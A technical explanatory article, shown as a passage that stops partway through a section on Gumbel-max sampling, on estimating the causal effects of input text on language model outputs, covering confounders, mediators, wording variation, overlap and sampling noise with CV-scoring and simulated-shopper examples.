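# Methods for estimating the causal effects of input text on language model outputs

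## What it means for input text to cause an output

A language model takes a text and returns probabilities for what comes next. It works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ given an input $x$ is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The input $x$ is everything the model receives before it answers, including the question, any instructions, retrieved documents, and earlier turns of a conversation. Researchers usually summarize the model's output distribution with a simpler quantity, $f(x)$, such as the probability of answering "yes" or a list of class probabilities. Most chatbots sample each token at random, so a single answer is a noisy estimate of $f(x)$.

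Researchers who study the causal effects of input text try to determine how $f(x)$ would change if some part or property of $x$ were different. That part or property is called the *treatment*, a term from medical trials.

People study how input text affects outputs partly to audit models for bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in whether their name is distinctively Black or distinctively White. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) extends the idea to other demographic traits, changing one at a time while keeping qualifications fixed. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) examines what is rewarded by reward models, which stand in for human judges when developers train a language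 model. Someone reading a search engine's AI-written answer may also wonder which part of the source material led to it, which is the question *TokenShapley* (2025) addresses. Researchers call this task context attribution. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines it as splitting the context into units and scoring each unit's contribution to the response.

It is easy to misidentify what caused an output. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 paired résumé comparisons in which a common audit protocol, forcing the model to pick one of two candidates, gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. The model appeared to favor one group, choosing the other only about two-fifths as often, but the question format and the order of the candidates produced the gap.

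### Potential outcomes and the do-operator

Give a patient a drug and there will be some outcome, $Y(1)$. Withhold it and there will be another, $Y(0)$. These are the patient's *potential outcomes*, and the causal effect of the drug on this patient is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody ever sees both, because the patient either took the drug or didn't. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. They mostly settle for the average treatment effect,

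$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

and estimate it by flipping a coin to decide who gets the drug, which makes the two groups alike on average.

Without random assignment, comparing groups can mislead. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, imagine a forum where posts with a female icon get fewer likes. The icon may put readers off, or the users who choose it may write more often about topics that get few likes anyway.

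Judea Pearl's *do-operator* expresses this difference in notation. $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1]$ is the average outcome among cases where the treatment $T$ happens to be 1. $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=1)]$ is the average outcome if we set $T$ to 1 in every case, regardless of what normally determines it. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder et al., 2019) gives the example of a collection of photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. A bicycle detector will score the photographs with cars higher on average. But if editing the cars out of the bicycle photographs doesn't change their scores, the cars were not causing the higher scores.

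### A CV-scoring model that does not react to career gaps

Take an invented model that scores CVs between 0 and 1. It gives 0.8 to a CV that shows a degree and 0.5 to one that doesn't. Career gaps make no difference to the score. Now suppose 20% of the CVs with a gap show a degree, against 70% of the CVs without one. An auditor who averages the scores in each group finds:

- with a gap: $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.56$
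- without a gap: $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$

The apparent effect of a gap is −0.15, but the true effect is zero, because adding or removing a gap in any of these CVs does not change the score.

The degree is a *confounder*. It accompanies the treatment (people with degrees might find their next job faster, and so have fewer gaps) and it also affects the output, so the simple comparison mixes the two. Comparing like with like removes the problem. Among CVs with a degree the score is 0.8 with or without a gap, and among the rest it is 0.5 either way. If half of all the CVs have a gap, 45% of the pool shows a degree, and

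$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(\text{gap})] = 0.45 \times 0.8 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.635 = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(\text{no gap})].$$

This kind of adjustment rests on three assumptions, which Feder and colleagues set out. The analyst must have measured every confounder (conditional ignorability). Every kind of CV must have some chance of occurring both with and without a gap (positivity). There must be no hidden versions of a gap that affect the score differently (consistency). All three are harder to defend for text than for drugs. Politeness, length, topic and dialect could all be confounders, and no test on the data can confirm that the list is complete. Positivity is also doubtful, because a text often contains phrases that make the treatment almost certain.

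Goyal and colleagues showed that an established method can make the CV auditor's mistake on a real network. They trained the network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to disregard colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. But TCAV, which scores concepts using directions in a network's internal representation, still gave colour a score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused this score.

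### The effect of a concept, on average and for one text

A degree or a career gap is a *concept*, a property of the text that a person can recognise and name. To say what it means to change one, Goyal and colleagues use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from outside noise. They wrote theirs for images, and Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, carried it over to text:

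$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\varepsilon_C), \qquad X = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \varepsilon_X)$$

Here the $C$'s are concepts, $X$ is the text, and the $\varepsilon$'s are noise, meaning everything else that shaped the applicant and the writing. The model under study then reads $X$ and returns $f(X)$. The *average concept effect* (CaCE) of changing a concept $C$ from $c$ to $c'$ is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)].$$

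This is the ATE again, with a concept as the treatment and the model's output as the outcome.

An average is of little help to an applicant who wants to know about one CV. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, therefore defined the *individual concept effect* (ICaCE). For a text $x$ that arose under circumstances $\varepsilon$ with the concept at $c$,

$$\text{ICaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c'), \varepsilon] - f(x).$$

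The paper uses restaurant reviews, where $\varepsilon$ represents one diner's visit. The ICaCE compares the model's prediction for the actual review $x$ with its prediction for the review of the same visit if, for example, the food had been bad. Given a text $x'$ that serves as this second review, the effect is $f(x') - f(x)$. In the CV example, removing the degree has an ICaCE of −0.3 for every CV that lists one.

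If $f$ returns a list of probabilities, the subtraction gives a list of differences. *CausaLM* reduces this list to one number by adding up the absolute differences, so a change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) counts as an effect of 0.6. The sum doesn't show which class gained probability.

An average effect also depends on which texts go into it. Suppose a second model adds its 0.3 for a degree only when the CV has no gap. It gives 0.8 to a CV with a degree and no gap, and 0.5 to everything else. A gap now costs a graduate 0.3 and costs other applicants nothing. Let $W=1$ mean that a CV has a gap, and write $X(1)$ and $X(0)$ for the versions of that CV with and without it. Two averages are then of interest, the average treatment effect on the treated and on the untreated:

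$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[f(X(1)) - f(X(0)) \mid W=1]$$
$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}[f(X(1)) - f(X(0)) \mid W=0]$$

Of the CVs with a gap, 20% show a degree, so the ATT is $0.2 \times (-0.3) = -0.06$. Of those without a gap, 70% do, so the ATU is $0.7 \times (-0.3) = -0.21$. The ATE weights the two by group size, and is −0.135 if the groups are equal. An employer worried about how the model has treated applicants with gaps wants the ATT, while someone thinking of taking a year off wants the ATU. Reber and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect these numbers to agree, and that the choice between them should depend on the question.

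### When the treatment changes other things

In the example so far, degrees lead to fewer career gaps. If people instead leave university to care for a relative and never go back, the gap causes the missing degree. All the percentages and scores stay the same. But even though the first model doesn't react to gaps, a career gap now lowers an applicant's score by 0.15, because it lowers the chance of a degree from 70% to 20%.

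In this version the degree is a *mediator*, a property through which the treatment affects the output. The *total effect* of a gap, through all routes, is −0.15, while the *direct effect*, with the degree held fixed, is zero. The auditor can't tell from the table of scores which version is true, and has to know or assume how the CVs came about.

Whether the direct or the total effect matters depends on the audit's purpose. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates a direct effect by quoting an American court on discrimination, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race and everything else been equal. The name-swapping audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also measures a direct effect, since the two candidates have identical schooling by design. It cannot detect disadvantage that reaches the score through schooling. The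 direct and total effects can differ in the simulated CVs of Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, where gender influences an applicant's quality label only through mediators such as education and work experience. A model that learned exactly this pattern would show a total effect of gender but no direct effect.

"Direct effect" itself needs splitting once effects interact. Pearl's *controlled* direct effect fixes the mediator at a value the analyst picks. The *natural* direct effect leaves it at whatever value it would have had without the treatment. With $x$ for treated, $x^*$ for untreated and $Z$ for the mediator,

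$$\text{CDE}_z = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,z} - Y_{x^*,z}], \qquad \text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

In the second model, a degree counts only without a gap. If we still assume that gaps make people less likely to have degrees, the controlled direct effect of a gap is −0.3 when we give everyone a degree and 0 when we give nobody one. The natural direct effect is −0.21, because 70% of people would have had a degree without the gap and each of them loses 0.3. The natural indirect effect compares CVs without gaps, changing only their degree status to what it would have been with a gap, and is $0.56 - 0.71 = -0.15$. The total effect is $0.5 - 0.71 = -0.21$. The natural direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total, so a statement such as "40% of the effect runs through education" can be meaningless for a model with interactions.

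The term CaCE refers to two different quantities. In Goyal and colleagues' equations, the intervention overwrites one concept after $h$ has produced all of them, so the other concepts do not change. Toker and colleagues propagate the change through the causal graph before they generate the text. For the first CV model, in which gaps cause missing degrees, Goyal and colleagues' method gives 0 and Toker and colleagues' gives −0.15. The second method yields a *counterfactual text* in the full sense, the text as it would have been if one concept had been different and everything not caused by it had stayed the same.

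The distinction between total and direct effects also applies to the instructions for editing a text. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) use the example of a patient's message that mentions a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their causal graph, a bad cough can cause a sore throat, while loss of taste is a confounder because one disease causes both it and the cough. To estimate the total effect of a milder cough on a diagnosis, the editor must hold loss of taste fixed and let the sore throat improve. To estimate the direct effect, the editor must hold both loss of taste and the sore throat fixed.

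### Cutting a passage and changing a concept

Pearl points out that natural direct effects are rarely measurable in patients, because it would take testing the same people twice, once with the treatment and once without. But an experimenter can run a language model on $x$ and then on $x'$, with nothing carried over from the first run, and so observe both potential outcomes for any two fixed texts.

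When the treatment is a stretch of text, comparing the model's outputs with and without it almost fully defines its effect. For example, the effect of the line "2019–2021: career break" in a particular CV is the difference between the outputs for the CV with that line and the CV without it. Measuring this difference doesn't require a causal graph or a list of confounders, and repeated runs account for randomness in the output. The experimenter must still choose whether to shorten the CV or put filler in the line's place, but each option specifies an exact text.

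But the deletion has not removed the career gap, because the job above still starts in 2021 and the job below still ends in 2019. *CausaLM* makes the same point about news articles, where a classifier could probably still work out which politician an article is about after the name is deleted. A concept is spread over the whole text, and there are many ways to reword the text to change it. A gap can appear as "caring for a parent", as "unemployed", or only as a hole in the dates, and the model may score each differently.

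The consistency assumption fails here. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compared to What?* that swapping a patient's gender in a medical question is well defined as a replacement of tokens. But this leaves unspecified how the swap changes the model's interpretation of the question, because any wording also changes things other than gender. "The effect of gender" therefore doesn't refer to a single comparison until someone specifies which wordings count.

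Rerunning the model gives the exact value of $f(x')$ for any $x'$ we supply, but it doesn't produce $x'$ itself. For ordinary texts, we don't know $g$, the process in the structural causal model that turned a life into a CV. Sometimes even a fluent human editor would not know what to write. Feder, Keith and colleagues give the example of changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the country is supposed to have changed the subject matter or only the spelling, which is the mediator question again. Researchers do know $g$ when they built it themselves, as with the coloured bars or the simulated CVs of Toker and colleagues, who keep the noise fixed, change the concept and generate the text again.

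An effect can also be defined over many texts at once, without finding a counterfactual for each one. Wibisono and Wang (2026) do this for course descriptions and enrolment in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*. They don't compare two exact paragraphs, because almost no paragraph occurs twice in the records and no university wants the same paragraph for every course. The first problem doesn't arise with a language model, since we can run any paragraph we like, but the second does. Wibisono and Wang instead give each description a score, such as the share of readers who would call it formal. They then compare a weighting that favours high-scoring descriptions (formality "on") with one that favours low-scoring descriptions (formality "off"). All the texts compared are ones that people wrote, but whatever tends to accompany formality in them, such as length or subject matter, changes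 with it unless the analyst holds it fixed. Wibisono and Wang try to limit this by separating content from style and searching only within the style.

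## Why an edit to a text changes more than one thing

To measure how a career gap affects a CV's score, a researcher has to choose how the CV presents the gap. Suppose a model scores a CV at 0.70 when it shows no gap. With the line "full-time carer for a parent, 2019–2021", the score is 0.68. With "unemployed, 2019–2021" it is 0.55, and with only the dates missing it is 0.60. Each comparison is exact, but the gap lowers the score by 0.02, 0.15 or 0.10, depending on how the CV presents it.

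### One value, many wordings

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this problem in epidemiology with a hypothetical man who gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more. "A weight gain of 20 kilograms" is too vague to determine whether he has the heart attack, because diet and exercise also affect the heart in ways that don't involve weight. Similarly, each wording of a career gap gives the reader information besides the gap itself.

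VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write $Y_j(a, k)$ for the outcome of individual $j$ under treatment $a$ when it comes in version $k$. The assumption that versions don't matter is then

$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k') \quad \text{for all } j, a \text{ and all versions } k, k' \text{ of } a.$$

VanderWeele named this *treatment variation irrelevance* in 2009. Here $j$ is a text, $a$ is a value of the concept and $k$ is a wording. The assumption can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, a model prompted to list the applicant's previous employers might output the same list under all three wordings, even though its score changes.

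Yang and colleagues call any edit meant to change a concept a compound treatment, because the concept always comes with the particular words used to express it. They take three possible responses to this from the medical literature.

Narrowing the treatment to a specific edit, such as adding "unemployed, 2019–2021" below the last job on a résumé, makes its effect well defined. *Causal Inference* recommends refining a treatment until "no meaningful vagueness remains". A study of exercise should specify intensity and duration, but it needn't specify whether people run clockwise around the park. Only expert agreement determines which details can be left open, and the book accepts that later research may prove the experts wrong. Human agreement is even less reliable for language models, which sometimes change their answers after a rewording that any person would consider irrelevant.

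Narrowing also answers a smaller question. VanderWeele and Hernan describe a patient who must decide whether to have surgery but can't choose the surgeon, and so wants to know how the operation turns out across surgeons. An employer who receives CVs written by the applicants is in a similar position.

**One option is to show that the effect is stable across wordings.** In the example, the size of the effect varies with the wording. The auditor could still report that the gap lowers this CV's score under all three wordings, without giving a single number for the size. That would be only weak evidence about a fourth wording, such as "sabbatical".

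**Define an average over wordings.** VanderWeele and Hernan define an overall effect in which each individual gets the version they would have received under that treatment:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a, K^a(a))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a^*, K^{a^*}(a^*))]$$

Here $K^a(a)$ is the version that goes with $a$ for that individual. If 60% of applicants with a gap would mention caring, 20% would write "unemployed" and 20% would leave the period blank, the average effect on the example CV is $0.6 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times (-0.15) + 0.2 \times (-0.10) = -0.062$. If the shares are instead 10%, 60% and 30%, the average effect is −0.122, almost twice as large, even though the model and the CV are the same.

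The average effect also depends on which individuals receive which version of the treatment. *Causal Inference* describes two randomized trials with identical populations and protocols. In one, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, the hospital assigns surgeons without regard to risk, and many more patients die. So a statement that treatment is better on average always refers to some policy for assigning versions. Researchers who report an average concept effect should say which wordings they used, how often, and in which texts.

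Texts that people have already written add another complication. VanderWeele and Hernan show that anything that influences both the treatment and its version becomes a confounder, even if it affects the outcome in no other way. For example, professional CV writers might hide short employment gaps and describe the remaining ones kindly. The visible gaps would then come mostly from applicants without such help, and their blunter wording would make gaps look more harmful than they would be for applicants in general. Randomizing both the gap and its wording avoids this problem.

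Sometimes the version comes before the treatment, as when a person writes a message and someone later classifies it as polite. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss this order using a loneliness score that a researcher has split into "high" and "low". If the analyst has adjusted for all confounders of the underlying score, the comparison matches an experiment that gives one arm a random draw from the versions classed as high and the other arm a random draw from those classed as low. Researchers couldn't realistically run that experiment on loneliness, but they can easily run it on a language model by drawing polite and impolite messages from a collection and submitting them.

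Yang and colleagues use a variant of averaging to test whether a targeted edit changes the output more than a paraphrase does. They acknowledge that their tests measure an average over the wordings they used, not the effect of a variable such as gender itself.

### Facts the model fills in

An edit can change what a reader infers from a text even when the rest of the wording stays the same. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this when they used language models as substitutes for shoppers. They took 40 supermarket products and tested each at 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price. For every product and price, they asked gpt-4o-mini 50 times to play a customer and decide whether to buy. The prompt gave the category, product and price, but didn't mention that other prompts gave other prices. This followed the practice of blinding,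 in which experimenters usually keep human subjects unaware of the design.

In separate prompts, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in the price the customer paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product expired. All three rose with the stated price. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, where a high price often means that everything is expensive. But in an experiment on people, a randomly chosen price can't change what a customer paid last time. In a simulation, the model makes up the customer's past purchases to fit the stated price, so changing the price changes them too.

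The simulated purchases were implausible. Among about 1,000 Americans who answered a similar survey, demand fell as prices rose. The model's demand curve was an inverted U, with fewer purchases at low prices than at middle ones, even when the price of zero is excluded. The facts the model filled in could explain this, since a low price might imply that the product is about to expire. However, those facts and the purchase decisions came from separate prompts, so the experiment doesn't establish that the facts produced the curve.

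Stating the missing facts in the prompt does not always make the simulation more realistic. Adding demographic details brought the demand curve closer to the human one. But when Gui and Toubia also fixed the price of a competing product at $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know the competing price, but mentioning it in the prompt made the simulated customers base their decision on it.

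Gui and Toubia saw the same trade-off when they built simulated customers from real people's questionnaire answers. With 14 demographic variables, the average absolute difference between simulated and human purchase probabilities was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut it to 0.097. As they added more traits, the error mostly rose, to 0.203 with 25 variables and 0.193 with 30. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. Each control added to a prompt is new input with its own effects, whereas controlling for a variable in a regression leaves the data unchanged.

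Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. "Would the customer buy if we set the price to \$5?" and "Would a customer who finds the price at \$5 buy?" are different questions, as the do-operator makes explicit. No model, however capable, can answer both correctly if they share the same prompt. Their *unblinded* prompt explains that the price is a random draw from a given range and that the customer sees only one price. It reduced the error for every model they tested, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%.

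They also fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini (trained it further) on the human survey answers for three groups of products and tested it on the fourth. In some runs they mixed in Amazon purchase records, which contain no decisions against buying. The errors were:

| Fine-tuning data and prompt | Blinded test prompt | Unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
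| Survey, unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Fine-tuning helped far more than unblinding. The Amazon records did the most harm when both prompts were blinded, and unblinding only the test prompt removed nearly all of that harm.

Switching from the blinded to the unblinded prompt is a compound treatment, so it's hard to tell which part of the unblinded prompt helped. The blinded prompt tells the model that it is a customer, while the unblinded one tells it that it is an expert in predicting customers, mentions a survey, and gives the lowest and highest price. If those are the limits of the tested range, their midpoint is the product's regular price, which the blinded prompt doesn't give. Any of these changes might have improved the predictions even if the model didn't treat the price as randomized.

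Gui and Toubia use a language model's answers to estimate how people would respond, so for them an assumption that changes with the price is a source of error. In an audit of the model itself, such an assumption is a mediator, and its influence is part of the total effect. If the words "career break" lead a model to infer that the applicant was ill and lower the score, that drop is part of the effect of including those words. Unblinding would also be a mistake in most audits, because they are supposed to cover the prompts ordinary users send, and those prompts don't mention that the patient's gender was randomized.

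### Why adjusting for the whole text fails

Researchers who work with existing texts can't choose the wording, so they try to compare texts that differ only in the concept. This requires positivity, also called *overlap*.

Overlap fails if the analyst adjusts for the whole text. Let $T=1$ mean that a text is polite. The full text $X$ determines whether it is polite, so $P(T=1 \mid X)$ is always 0 or 1, and no impolite text has the same $X$ as a polite one. The analyst therefore has to adjust for less than the whole text, and whatever the adjustment leaves out may be a confounder.

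Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, built a framework around this dilemma. They divide a text into the *focal* attribute $a(X)$, which is 1 or 0, and the *non-focal* language $a^c(X)$, which is everything else. Funny film scripts, for instance, also tend to be optimistic. What Lin and colleagues call the natural effect of humour includes the effect of the optimism that usually comes with it. The *isolated effect* uses the same distribution $P^*$ of non-focal language on both sides of the comparison:

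$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{a^c \sim P^*}\big[Y(1, a^c) - Y(0, a^c)\big]$$

where the average also runs over readers. If $P^*$ is the distribution in the whole collection, this is an average treatment effect. Lin and colleagues estimate it with two models. The outcome model $g$ predicts a reader's response from the focal attribute and the rest of the text. The other model estimates how likely a text is to have its value of the attribute given the rest, and the weight $\gamma$ is one divided by that probability, with a minus sign for texts that lack the attribute. A gloomy comedy thus counts for more than a cheerful one. Together,

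$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[g(1, a^c) - g(0, a^c)] + \mathbb{E}[\gamma \,(Y - g(a, a^c))].$$

The second term corrects the first using the outcome model's errors on real responses. The formula gives the right answer if either $g$ or $\gamma$ is correct.

Nobody can write down all of the non-focal language, so in practice the models work from a summary of it. This might be a set of word categories or an *embedding*, a list of numbers with which a neural network represents a text. Leaving out something relevant causes *omitted-variable bias*. If $\tau_s$ is the effect computed from the summary, then

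$$|\tau_s - \tau| \le \sigma \, \nu \, C_Y \, C_D.$$

The fidelity measure $\sigma^2$ is the outcome model's mean squared error, and the overlap measure $\nu^2$ is the mean squared weight. Smaller is better for both. The analyst chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to express how much the missing properties could add to the outcome model and the weights, respectively.

Suppose half of the texts have the attribute, and a crude summary doesn't help predict which ones. Every weight is then 2 or −2, so $\nu = 2$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $C_Y C_D = 0.05$, the bias is at most 0.02. A richer summary might halve $\sigma$ to 0.1 but predict the attribute with about 98.4% certainty. The few texts that don't match the prediction then get weights above 60 in magnitude, $\nu$ rises to 8, and the bound doubles to 0.04 if $C_Y C_D$ stays the same. The richer summary probably leaves out less, which would lower $C_Y$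 and $C_D$, but the analyst can't verify by how much. Lin and colleagues also compute a *robustness value*, which is how much explanatory power the summary could be missing before the sign of the effect is in doubt.

They tested the method on Amazon reviews with a simulated outcome. They computed each review's number of "helpful" votes from ten word categories plus noise, so they knew every category's true effect. They then treated each category in turn as focal and gave the estimator between two and nine of the others. The estimates approached the true effects as the estimator received more categories. As expected, fidelity improved and overlap worsened, and robustness increased overall. This test is close to a best case, because the nine other categories together include everything else that determines the outcome, apart from the noise.

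Their test on real outcomes was less conclusive. It used Reddit posts by people taking the weight-loss drugs semaglutide or tirzepatide, and took the true effect from a clinical trial. Most of the estimates had the same sign as the trial's result, but every 95% confidence interval for an isolated effect included both that result and zero, so the data could not distinguish a successful estimate from no effect. The test also concerned the drugs' effects on the people who wrote the posts, as recorded in those posts, rather than the effects of the posts on readers.

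### Taking the treatment out of the embedding

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, try to keep a rich embedding and remove only the treatment from it. They generated texts with language models while turning up one internal feature at a time. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, often ones people can recognize. The researchers started with 300 texts from each of three collections (comments at Californian council meetings, American political advertisements and Reddit comments) and applied each feature at 25 strengths, producing 607,500 texts in total.

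After discarding incoherent texts, they compared the fifth where the feature was strongest with the fifth where it was weakest. They kept only source texts that had led to at least one text in each group, so that differences between sources would not distort the comparison. Turning up a feature can still change other properties of the text, so they also wanted to adjust for the embedding. But the full embedding predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to.

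Their remedy is *residualization*. They predict each number in the embedding from the treatment and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted values. Alternatively, they drop the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, which contained much of the information about the treatment. They prove that adjusting for the remaining embedding leaves a bias of at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much the other properties still differ between the two groups after the adjustment, and $L$ measures how strongly the outcome responds to those properties.

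In simulations with a true average effect of 5, adjusting for residualized embeddings gave much less bias and much lower root-mean-square error than adjusting for full embeddings. The improvement appeared across language models, features, collections and embedding models. However, Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated outcomes from the residualized embeddings, which favours their method because, apart from the treatment, nothing that residualization removed could affect the outcome.

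With real responses, residualization could bias the estimate. Suppose that making a message more polite also makes it 20 words longer on average, and that each word adds 0.01 to a reader's rating, while politeness has no effect. Polite messages average 120 words and the others 100. Residualizing the length subtracts each group's average, so a polite message of 120 words and an impolite one of 100 both have a residualized length of zero. Comparing messages with the same residualized length therefore still compares messages 20 words apart, and the analyst finds an effect of 0.2 where the true effect is zero. This is within the theorem's bound on the bias, $2 \times 0.01 \times 20 = 0.4$. Residualization restores overlap, but it can't separate politeness from a property that rises along with it. Separating them still requires an edit with few side effects, or measuring length separately and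 adjusting for it.

### When the reader is a language model

Lin et al. and Feldman et al. designed their methods for human readers. A language model can read each version of a text without having seen the other, so comparing two fixed texts doesn't require an overlap condition.

Overlap matters again when a researcher estimates the effect of a concept, such as politeness, from existing texts, because the full text determines whether it is polite. Edited texts can also lack overlap. If a rewriter lengthens every message that it makes polite, even a thousand rewrites will include none of the same length as its original, and running the model more often won't separate the effects of politeness and length. But the experimenter can write the missing texts, such as a short polite message or a long rude one, and test those. The experimenter can also rewrite both texts in each comparison, so that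 the rewriter's habits appear in both.

The summary of non-focal language also has to capture what influences the particular reader. Word categories chosen for their influence on people may miss punctuation or the order of the options, which can change a model's answer. The coding of the focal attribute has to suit the reader too, and Lin and colleagues assume the researcher has coded it correctly. *Causal Inference* notes that in a study of hiring discrimination the treatment is obesity "as perceived by the employer", regardless of the applicant's actual weight. If people label a message as polite but the model represents it as sarcastic, a comparison based on their labels measures the effect of politeness as people judge it, which may differ from the effect of politeness as the model represents it.

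## Comparing outputs when the model samples at random

Suppose a hiring model reads a CV and answers "yes" (invite the applicant) or "no". For a CV with a career gap, "yes" has a probability of 0.6. An auditor submits the CV once with the gap and gets "no", then once without it and gets "yes". The difference may not be an effect of the gap, because the model samples its answers at random. If the auditor had submitted the CV with the gap both times, the two answers would still have differed 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$).

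### Where the randomness comes from

At each step, the neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(\ell_v / \tau)}{\sum_{u} \exp(\ell_u / \tau)}$$

A separate procedure, the *sampler*, then draws one token at random and appends it to the text. The network computes new logits for the next step. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. If "yes" and "no" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

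Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling noise, and some simulated benchmarks rely on this, but it also changes what the experiment measures. An edit that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.7 then has no visible effect, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the answer every time.

### Two questions about the same edit

Suppose that removing the gap raises the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.7. This change in the distribution of answers is the *interventional* effect of the edit. A *counterfactual* question is about one answer the model actually gave, such as whether an applicant who got a "no" would have got a "yes" without the gap. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, stress that interventional and counterfactual questions belong to different levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Rerunning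 the model on the edited prompt doesn't answer the counterfactual question, because it draws new random noise instead of keeping everything else about the original run the same.

The individual concept effect (ICaCE) is interventional in this sense when $f(x)$ is a probability. It concerns a single text but covers all the answers the model might give to it.

Knowing both distributions exactly doesn't answer the counterfactual question. One sampler might draw a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" if $U$ is below the probability of "yes". With the same $U$ for both CVs, the answers differ only if $U$ falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10% of the time. A second sampler might treat the original CV the same way, but answer "no" to the edited CV if $U$ is below 0.3 and "yes" otherwise. The edited CV still gets a "yes" 70% of the time, but the two answers differ whenever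 $U$ is below 0.3 or above 0.6, which is 70% of the time. No test of the answers to either CV alone could distinguish these samplers. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result for models that predict the consequences of actions.

This is a problem for the flip rate, the share of inputs for which the answer changes after an edit. With independent draws, the answers to the two CVs differ with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.46$. So the flip rate for this edit is 10%, 46% or 70%, depending on how the draws are paired. An edit that does nothing would have a higher flip rate under independent draws, 48%.

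### Three ways to handle the noise

The simplest approach is to skip sampling and compare the model's probabilities for each output. This works well for yes/no and multiple-choice questions if the researcher can see those probabilities. For longer answers, a researcher can compute how likely one response is under each prompt, but there are too many possible responses to do this for all of them.

Drawing many samples under each prompt works with any model that a researcher can query. In the CV example, the variance of a single answer (counting "yes" as 1) is 0.24 with the gap and 0.21 without it. Estimating the difference of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 therefore takes $(0.24 + 0.21)/0.05^2 = 180$ runs per CV. Comparing free-text answers requires a measure of distance between two sets of responses. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses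 distances between embeddings and reports an effect size for the shift in responses along with a p-value. The result is reliable only to the extent that these distances match human judgments of similarity.

Researchers can also reuse the same random noise under both prompts. With the first sampler above, the difference between paired answers is 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.09. Reaching the same standard error then takes 36 pairs of runs instead of 180.

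### Gumbel-max sampling

A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and there are many ways to share noise among them. Ravfogel and colleagues and, independently, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, chose the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each token $v$, the sampler draws a separate noise value $g_v = -\log(-\log V)$, where $V$ is uniform between 0 and 1. It adds this value to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total:

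$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \,(\log p_v + g_v)$$

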